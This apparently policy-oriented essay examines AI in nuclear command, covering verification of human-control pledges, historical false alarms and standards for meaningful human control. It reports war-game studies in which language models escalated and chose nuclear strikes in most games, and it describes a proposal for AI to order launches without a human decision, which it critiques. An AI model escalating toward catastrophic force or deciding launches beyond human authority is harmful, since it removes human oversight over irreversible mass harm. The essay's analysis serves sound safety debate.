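India's position shifted slightly on 19 October 2026, when Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He said India espouses the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times (2026). That principle is about as narrow as the US–China wording, and India had abstained on the wider resolution a year earlier. Tewari also said India was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons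 first into a multilateral legal commitment, but he does not seem to have made the same offer for human control.

India would give up very little at present by committing to human control of its nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, finds little sign that the country will automate its nuclear command in the next few years, because its politicians insist on controlling the weapons and its military AI industry is young. The commentary also advises India against a rigid doctrine as its rivals adopt AI. That advice is a reason to seek a firmer commitment while India still has little to give up.

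Tewari spoke during the session whose agenda included the follow-up to resolution 80/23. The First Committee voted on other nuclear texts that month, including a Japan-led resolution that 150 countries supported, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It is unclear from press reports whether states also voted on a new text about AI in nuclear command. The 2025 resolution did not require a vote, because an agenda item only guarantees an opportunity for debate.

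A month later, on 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the leaders of the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Their declaration has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. The full text, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control. According to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026), the White House and the Russian foreign ministry published versions that differ mainly in the order of the names.

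In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that goes back to Ronald Reagan. All five nuclear-weapon states had repeated it in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three countries also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It could cover AI in nuclear command, and it would bring Russia into the conversation that the United States and China began in Lima. But the countries set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he was talking about AI in general, and the remark is not in the declaration.

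By late November 2026, the United States, China, Britain, France and India had all publicly accepted that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia had blocked that idea at the NPT conference and signed a declaration that omits it.

### Checking a pledge about software

If Russia joined the others, they would still have to decide whether to believe its pledge. Treaties that limit nuclear arsenals rely largely on counting. Satellites can photograph silos, bombers and submarines in port. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could also visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried.

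Counting missiles and warheads does not show whether a launch requires a human decision. Suppose a country has 100 silos whose crews have to turn keys to launch, and technicians install an update that lets the warning computer send the launch signal itself. The silos would look the same in satellite images, and the missiles would carry the same number of warheads. The country could also remove the update before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

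Inspecting the software would not solve the problem. States are unlikely to show rivals the program that controls their missiles, because an attacker could use a flaw in it to block or even cause a launch. Inspectors who did see the program would need to be sure that the silos were running that version, that nobody would change it after they left, and that no second system elsewhere could send the same signal. ORF reports that non-nuclear states see this difficulty as a danger in itself, because rivals that can't tell how far the other side has automated may assume the worst.

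Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to obtain and to fake. The Furtherance orders for an automatic American response were secret, and no public policy paper of the 1960s would have revealed them. Doctrine matters more for its effects inside a government than as evidence. An engineer building a new warning system can treat the published policy as a requirement, and an officer who thinks a proposal violates the policy can cite it when objecting. In countries that allow such questions, legislators can also ask the defence ministry how it has applied the policy. The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 is useful mainly because of these internal effects.

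States could go further and exchange descriptions of their procedures. They might explain how many people have to confirm a warning, what happens if the leader can't be reached, and whether anyone can still refuse after the order arrives. A false account would be difficult to keep up over years of meetings between officers who know the work, and it would have to fit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. However, an enemy could use an accurate account to identify and kill the people whose agreement is required. Governments could probably describe the roles without giving names and places, though Russia may think that even the roles reveal too much.

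Russia and the United States have set a modest precedent for handling false alarms jointly. Around New Year 2000, their officers watched missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case computers that misread the date produced a false alarm. If a warning had appeared, each side could have asked the other about it at once, without learning how the other would launch. A similar centre could deal with false alarms from AI without anyone having to verify the software.

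Keeping warheads away from missiles offers stronger evidence of human control because it does not depend on what a program is supposed to do. If a country stores its warheads several kilometres from its missiles, no software can launch a nuclear attack until people have moved and fitted them. Older verification methods, such as satellites and inspectors, can observe some of this work. However, a country that expects a surprise attack will want some weapons ready to fire, and a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads.

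For weapons that are ready to fire, separation can mean a gap in the launch circuit that only a person can close by hand. A state might let inspectors examine such a switch in one randomly chosen silo without showing them the codes or the rest of the system. They could confirm that the switch works and that the launch circuit runs through it, but they couldn't rule out another circuit. Perimeter, for example, can bypass the crews in the silos, so an inspector who watched a crew turn its keys would learn nothing about that route.

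A unilateral review does not depend on trust between states, because the state examines its own systems for its own benefit. The Pentagon commissioned a "fail-safe" review of its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Reviewers with full access can look for the second route that foreign inspectors would miss. They can also find unintended automation, as when one contractor's software passes a warning to another's and the officer in between no longer has to do anything. A leader has good reason to want to know about such automation, whatever the other side is doing. Other governments would have to take the result largely on trust, although a published list of faults found and corrected would be more convincing than a statement that there were none.

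How much of this evidence applies to a pledge depends on the pledge's wording. Nobody can inspect "human control", but inspectors could partly check, and reviewers could thoroughly check, a promise that no missile in a silo can fire until two people have each closed a switch by hand. Such a promise would not cover the warning and advice that reach the president, which no switch can protect. It would also require Russia to change or disconnect part of Perimeter.

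## The case for and against banning autonomous launch

A state that fitted each of its silos with a switch only a person can close would give up the option of automatic launch. Few governments say they want that option, but some strategists have argued that they should want it.

### The argument from error

Most supporters of a ban use some version of this argument:

- Nobody can undo a nuclear launch.
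- Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
- Real attacks are too rare for anyone to train or test a launch system on them.
- A human can doubt a warning for reasons that are not in the system's data.
- Therefore no machine should decide to launch.

The claim about training and testing is only partly true. Engineers can measure false alarms using decades of data from days without an attack. They can also check whether a satellite detects a single missile, because states regularly test missiles. But they can't measure how the whole system would perform against hundreds of missiles while the enemy jams or destroys some of the sensors. To be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of such attacks, they would have to watch it detect about 300 in a row, and no such attack has ever happened. Simulated attacks help only if the designers have guessed correctly what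 a real one would look like.

The conclusion also requires either that people would make fewer disastrous mistakes than the machine, or that a mistaken launch is so much worse than a late one that a state should accept the delay. The second claim is easier to defend, because a state whose submarines survive can answer a real attack hours later.

### What a warning is worth

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why even a good sensor is not enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000.

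Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would report 99 of them. It would also report about 10,000 attacks that never happened. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore 99 in about 10,100, or roughly 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

Suppose a second sensor of the same quality were added, with errors independent of the first. Both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both gave an alarm, it would be a real attack about 99% of the time.

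That improvement depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If both sensors send their data through the same faulty computer, the second will sound whenever the first does, and still only about 1% of double alarms will be real attacks. Even if only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, there will be about 100 false double alarms alongside the 98 real ones, and the chance that a double alarm is a real attack drops to 49%. Designers can remove the shared causes they know about, such as a common power supply, but there may be others.

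The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis the daily chance might be one in 1,000, and a single alarm from the same sensor would then mean an attack about 91% of the time. That starting figure has to come from a judgement about what the other government wants, because no sensor can supply it. A leader who has just spoken to her opponent may have information that the software lacks. But if she wrongly expects an attack, she will believe an alarm that she ought to doubt.

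### Four false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's systems had treated a drill as a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local fault. But the command centres all got their information from the same computers, so their agreement was very weak evidence of an attack. Kimball (2019) recounts that American bombers and missiles went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off. Officers doubted the warning because the satellites and radars themselves had detected nothing.

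On 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD's computers again raised false alarms. Commonplace Facts (2015) traces both to the failure of a 46-cent chip. Duty officers again compared the computer's message with the warning sensors, which showed nothing unusual, and called off the alert. During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

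Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent Carter a memo about the 1980 alarms. According to Time's summary, he warned that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading signs of attack. He also assured Carter that nobody would do anything irretrievable on the basis of ambiguous computer data. He could promise this only because the computers could not launch the weapons without people.

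On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm. He later said he had been far from certain. The reasons he gave were that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the radars had not confirmed the launches.

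The alarm of 25 January 1995 was caused by a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the radar crews had not received the message. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket saw that it was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A second sensor would not have prevented the alarm, because it would have detected the same rocket.

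The four cases are strong evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, but weaker evidence that only a human could have noticed the failures. Software could have checked the computer's message against the sensors in 1979 and 1980, and calculated the rocket's path in 1995. Only Petrov relied on a judgement about what an enemy would want. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore attacks by five missiles, but she would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who discovered the rule could have killed the leadership with five missiles.

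The record also doesn't show that people reliably catch such errors. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so anyone studying the record would probably find no such war, whether the danger had been small or large. Four cases would prove little even without this bias. If each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of a launch, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been 41%. The bias is only partial, because a mistaken launch might have led to a limited war with many survivors. It also affects evidence about what caused the alarms less than evidence about how they ended, since the chip would have been just as faulty if the officers had believed the alarm.

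### Responsibility and authority

Two other arguments for a ban do not depend on error rates. One is that somebody must answer for a decision to kill millions of people, and a machine can't. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007, about autonomous weapons in general, that it would be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for what such a weapon did on its own.

The planners who set the launch threshold can arguably be blamed for an automatic launch, much as ministers were responsible for Robodebt, though after a nuclear war there may be no court to try them. Responsibility also matters before the decision. A president who must order the deaths herself has a reason to hesitate that planners setting the threshold years earlier do not feel in the same way. In 1981 the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed implanting the launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so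 that the president would have to kill one person by hand before killing millions. His friends in the Pentagon objected that the president might then never give the order. Fisher wanted the president to feel what the order meant, and an automatic system would remove that experience.

The argument from political authority supports a ban because the decision to launch belongs to an office-holder authorised by the constitution. An automatic system could carry out the wishes of a president who lost the last election, though her successor could review and approve the system on his first day. The argument also has little force against a dictatorship, and even in the United States one person can order a launch without asking Congress. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, has argued that this power is already incompatible with democracy. The argument from political authority is a good reason to make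 a launch order expire when the person who gave it loses authority, but it doesn't rule out automation by itself.

### Two automated systems

Suppose two rival states each have software that raises its own side's alert level when the other side's rises. A routine exercise sets off the first increase, and each system then treats the other's response as a new threat, though both programs might be working as their designers intended.

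Two pricing programs interacted in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program set its price for a biology textbook slightly below a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price about 27% above the first seller's, so both prices kept rising. Neither seller noticed until the book cost more than $23 million. The sellers could correct the price the next day, but two states could not undo nuclear launches by their autonomous systems.

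One argument for automation is that fixed rules are more predictable than frightened leaders. That would help if each state knew the other's rules, but both have strong reasons to keep them secret, so each can test its system only against its own guess about the enemy's. There is some evidence of danger from war games, though not from real crises. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

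### War games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the opposing leaders of eight imaginary countries. The models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now outdated.

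Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash at King's College London. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

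The study became known for finding that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon against a military target in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 of 21. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is instead the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals. Both figures are shares of games, not of the models' individual decisions.

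Three games reached full-scale nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two a random "accident" turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this part of the design. Accidents could occur only after a model had chosen a nuclear-level action, and they always made that action more aggressive. Payne's count of how often each model crossed a nuclear threshold includes these accidental escalations.

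The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities gained little ground unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could see the results of earlier turns. Some instructions encouraged escalation more directly, such as one scenario's statement that success required "decisive nuclear action". A human player trying to win might also have used nuclear weapons, and Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier study of a US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

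The results also depend heavily on the game. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes two simulated crises between nuclear-armed neighbours in which the players set their own goals and avoided war. The organisers had expected escalation because of the work by Rivera's team and Payne. In Payne's games, Claude used nuclear weapons against a copy of itself by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 and its copy played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

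The 95% figure therefore doesn't show how likely a real system is to launch. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to estimate rates reliably, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported on it.

The change in GPT-5.2's behavior under time pressure is more useful evidence. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game that had one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Still, engineers who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged its behavior. This supports the claim that nobody can adequately test a launch system before the crisis it is meant for.

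### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known case for automation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American nuclear strategists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that new weapons may soon leave the president too little time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and avoid radar. They proposed that the president choose responses to various attacks in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select one of those responses based on its own assessment of the threat, and order the launch.

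They are less confident about this than their title suggests. They say that AI has had many failures and that a program can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. They also describe three alternatives. The United States could build forces that are more likely to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is preparing to attack, or press its rivals to negotiate by placing missiles so close to them that they too have little time to respond.

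O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The proposal's basic problem is that deciding faster does not improve the evidence. The software cannot respond to a stealthy missile that the radars miss. If a missile arrives in six minutes, a second independent sensor may not have time to confirm the first, in which case the system would have to act on a single alarm.

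Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on forces that can survive a first strike means accepting many American deaths. But an automatic launch would not save those people, because it does not stop the incoming warheads. It would mainly keep American missiles from being destroyed in their silos. The United States already has missile submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, and it could make its land-based missiles mobile. Lowther and McGiffin call that a radical change to a modernisation plan that they expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The expense counts against the change, but a president with surviving forces would have hours to find out whether the attack was real.

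### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

A better argument for automation, and the one behind Perimeter, is that killing a country's leaders should not prevent it from retaliating. An automatic system would also make the threat to retaliate more credible, because a leader whose country is already in ruins has little to gain by carrying it out.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* reports that they asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. When a machine controlled the threatened strike, the public was over 13% more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support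 abandoning Estonia's defence. Many people in both groups did not change their minds. Automation may thus make a threat somewhat more convincing, but in this scenario the threat helped an aggressor.

The benefit of automation also has to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch. In the earlier example, a daily chance of attack of one in a million is about one in 2,700 a year. Suppose automation would halve that chance, and a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack. The system is then worthwhile only if it launches by mistake less than once in about 5,500 years. If it launches on a single alarm, it will do so by mistake about once in 27 years. If it requires two completely independent alarms, it will do so about once in 270,000 years, and automation looks attractive. But if one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that sets off both, the system will launch by mistake about once in 2,700 years,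 and the added risk will be twice the benefit. A government would have to be extremely sure that its sensors were independent, and the alarm of 1979 shows how easily it could be wrong.

A state can also rely on people to retaliate after its leaders are dead. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who are to open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed, so a person must still establish that there has been an attack. A state without submarines can use predelegation, despite its risks. The ban would most disadvantage a state with few weapons, no safe place to hide them and leaders who live near a hostile border. Even that state would do better to rely on an officer, who can wait until a weapon has exploded, than on a machine that reacts to the first alarm.

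### Panic in the last minutes

People decide less well when they are woken at three in the morning and given six minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin fear "confusion and paralysis" and describe AI as weighing alternatives without emotion. A leader might also be drunk, ill or convinced that the enemy is bluffing.

Paralysis is the less dangerous of these failures, because a leader who does nothing for an hour can usually still retaliate. Fear may also help. Payne thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that language models may treat nuclear use so calmly because they lack that fear. This is speculation, but at least as plausible as the idea that calmness improves launch decisions.

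A leader who panics and launches is a much more serious problem, and a ban on autonomous launch would not stop her. Some leaders might well do worse than a well-designed machine. The LessWrong post suggests letting an AI veto a launch but never start one. The ban would permit this, since a person would still have to decide to launch. However, an enemy who learned how to trigger the veto could prevent retaliation, so a state would probably let the leader override it, and a panicking leader might do so. Planning to wait until warheads have landed before launching would be more effective, because it would remove most of the time pressure on the leader.

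### A ban that is easy to promise

Some critics think the ban is harmless but irrelevant, because governments can promise it without visibly changing anything. Payne told Axios (2026), in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The New Republic similarly argues that reassurances about humans in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, in which a state uses AI to predict an enemy launch and disable the missiles beforehand. A mistaken prediction could lead a state to attack another country's nuclear forces even if no machine launches a nuclear weapon.

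The critics are probably right that decision support is now the greater danger, since automation bias could let a faulty assessment mislead a president long before anyone considers automating the launch. That is a reason to add limits on decision support, but it does not show that autonomous launch should be legal. A promise that is easy to keep now is still worth having if it may become hard to keep later. Lowther and McGiffin's argument will become more tempting as missiles get faster, and a state will find it easier to rule out an automatic system before it has built one. Scharre and Depp regard the US–China statement on human control as a valuable first step, with much work still to do.

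The more worrying version of the objection is that governments will offer the ban in place of stricter rules. A minister who has promised that no machine will ever launch a missile may find it easier to dismiss questions about the software that assesses warnings. Nobody can say how likely this is. Campaigners can reduce the risk by asking for the ban and the stricter rules separately, and by asking governments that have made the easy promise of a ban how often their officers reject the software's assessments.

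## What meaningful human control requires

The rate at which officers reject a warning system's assessments is some evidence of the officers' influence, but it doesn't show whether they were able to judge those assessments, because an officer could reject one in ten at random. A standard for human control therefore also has to cover the conditions in which the person decides. Such a standard is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from a debate about conventional weapons, and people still disagree about what it means.

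### From a campaign phrase to the UN talks

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons. Article 36 wanted it to explain what that meant, and called for meaningful control over each individual attack. In a later paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target. She takes part in every attack but has no real control, because she doesn't understand what she is attacking.

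Also in 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By 2014, Article 36's phrase was central to the talks.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, uses a different phrase from "meaningful human control". It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

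A commander can exercise judgment much earlier than control. Suppose a ship's captain switches on a system that will shoot at any incoming missile for the next six hours. She has judged that nothing else will fly towards the ship as fast as a missile, and that judgment may well satisfy the directive. Whether she could follow each attack and stop it would also matter under Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. The directive does firmly require that trained operators find the controls easy to understand, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use.

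The UN talks eventually combined the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes. Delegations were still debating what that meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how they adopted a report by consensus a year later. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Türkiye then stated that the references to control create no new legal standards and don't require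 constant direct human control, according to a UN transcript.

In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. But the treaty's parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). These governments can accept the term "human control" because they have not agreed to any obligations under it.

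### Two conditions for control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise account, with two conditions for when people control a system that acts without their direct involvement.

The first condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The city in the earlier example has no reason to stop a tenant's housing benefit because of another woman's wages, but its program does so. The program would fail this condition even if an official pressed a button each time. The program would come closer to meeting the condition if it also compared addresses and tax numbers.

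Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmer knows that the program confuses people who share a name, but believes that officials check every match. The official who signs the decisions knows that she'll have to answer for them, but believes that the matches are reliable. Neither meets the condition, because each has only part of the knowledge it requires.

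As Liu and Xu explain, the two conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

Tracing is harder when the system is a network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the UN experts' description covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". In a military network, circumstances may determine which sensor finds a target, which program confirms it and which weapon fires. If nobody knows in advance which components the system will use, a commander can hardly understand it.

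Neither condition requires a person to approve the action. The missile system that launches at a fixed threshold fails the tracking condition because it would respond to a sensor fault, while its planners wanted it to respond only to a real attack. But if engineers built an almost infallible detector, and planners who understood it accepted responsibility for what it did, the system would seem to satisfy both conditions without a human decision to launch. The theory therefore explains well why a token signature isn't control, but justifying a ban on autonomous launch requires a further argument, such as that the detector would be impossible to test.

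### Soldiers, product designers and commanders

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from the soldier instead. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, they listed three elements of meaningful human control:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to tell whether the attack is lawful.
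- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, allow effective control.

They also warned against an idealised standard that people have seldom met in war. Bomber crews in the Second World War often couldn't see what they were hitting. A definition that excludes most weapons armies have used for decades doesn't identify what is new about autonomy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies similar ideas to civilian products. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people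 must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A developer could supply a well-designed override button to an office whose staff have 12 seconds to review each file. A court might read "support" to include enough time, but a caseload limit would be much easier to enforce.

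Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They think "control" suggests a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. In the Australian doctrine they use, command means having responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions and leading, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which the commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose. One officer could direct many robots this way without approving each movement.

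This account of what an officer in charge of 100 drones can do is probably realistic. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on several of its principles. Mission command is a poor fit for nuclear launch, because a leader who states her purpose and lets a machine decide when to fire has done much the same as the planners who set the threshold.

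### Six items

These accounts support a checklist for the person who is supposed to be in control:

- **Information:** she can see the evidence in this case and knows when the software tends to fail.
- **Time:** she can examine the evidence before the decision takes effect.
- **Competence:** she has the training to judge the evidence and recognise an unusual case.
- **Authority to refuse:** she can reject the output without anyone's permission and without being punished for it.
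- **Independence from the machine's framing:** she can consult evidence and consider options that the machine did not select.
- **Responsibility:** she knows that she will have to answer for the decision, and others can find out what she did.

Information and competence appear in nearly every account. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), for example, calls users' understanding of how a system functions a key component of meaningful control. The requirement of authority to refuse comes mainly from Article 14, and that of responsibility from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Article 36 listed timely human action in a 2016 paper.

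Independence is the least developed item. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. An official who knows she tends to trust the software too much still can't correct for that if everything on her screen comes from the software.

None of these six items can make up for the lack of another. For example, ten years' experience is little use to someone who has 12 seconds per file. The definition of meaningful human control in the 2023 American bill on nuclear launch contained none of them.

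### A benefits officer

The official in the first example sees only the software's verdict and confirms 400 stopped payments a day, which gives her 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and she has seven hours a day for casework, she can decide 28 cases a day, and the city needs 15 officials to handle 400. Needing that many staff would give the city a good reason to improve the program so that it wrongly flags fewer tenants.

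A caseload limit should allow for difficult cases. A reviewer with a daily quota of 28 files will have to rush if ten of them need an hour each. A better rule would guarantee her time for each type of case and let her carry unfinished work over to the next day. Payments should continue until she decides.

She needs the payroll record itself, with the employer's name and the worker's address, and the tenant's reply if there is one. She should also know that the program matches people only by name and birth date, and how often those matches have been wrong. Her training should cover past cases in which the program made a mistake, and enough housing law to recognise when an exception applies.

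A reviewer's authority to reject an automated decision depends on how her office treats disagreement. If she can confirm a decision to stop someone's payments with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to reject it, she has a reason to confirm doubtful cases. A target for money saved would have the same effect. The office should make both choices equally easy and judge her work by whether her decisions were correct.

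To help her judge independently, the office could show her the two women's records and ask for a provisional view before revealing the program's verdict. She should also be able to phone the tenant or the employer.

The official must record her reasons so that she can be held responsible for the decision. She might write that the payroll address differs from the tenant's and that the bakery has never heard of her. "System match confirmed" would not be enough, because it only repeats the output. If writing the reasons takes three minutes per case, she can decide 23 cases a day, and the city needs 18 officials. The managers who set her workload should also have to explain their decisions, because otherwise she may be blamed for errors she had no time to find.

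Many cities wouldn't pay for 18 officials, and a ban on unreviewable decisions wouldn't require them to, because the checklist would apply to the person who hears appeals. If 5% of the 400 tenants appealed, one official could give each of the 20 appeals the full 18 minutes. The city would still need to check a random sample of the other cases, because many tenants never appeal.

### A leader facing a missile warning

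No one can appeal a nuclear launch, so the person who decides beforehand has to meet all six conditions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Some of those safeguards could come from the checklist.

The leader needs information from at least two independent kinds of sensor. Officers should tell her what each has detected and whether the sensors share any equipment, because a combined estimate of "95% certain" would hide a fault they share. Officers should also tell her what they don't yet know, such as whether the radars could have detected the missiles by now.

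Six minutes is too short for a decision about millions of lives under almost any reading of the requirement that a leader have enough time to decide. A state can meet that requirement only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for the leader to wait until the warheads have arrived.

Leaders need practice to make a launch decision competently, and their exercises should include convincing false alarms. If the warning in every exercise turns out to be real, leaders learn to expect a real attack. Anyone who might inherit the decision needs the same practice, since the first person to take the call may not be the president.

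A head of state can always refuse to launch, but the people who carry out her order also need some authority to refuse. Two-person rules already prevent any officer in a missile silo from launching alone. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a similar rule for the top of the American system, under which the defence secretary would have to certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. To prevent mistaken launches, the rule would also have to cover launch on warning, because a launch in response to a false warning is a first use. An enemy could try to block retaliation by killing one of the officials, so each would need several deputies.

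Decision-makers find it hardest to judge independently of the machine's framing when software both assesses the warning and drafts the options. One remedy is to give an officer who works outside the warning centre direct access to the sensor data and the job of finding innocent explanations, such as a research rocket. Every list of options should also include waiting, whatever the software recommends.

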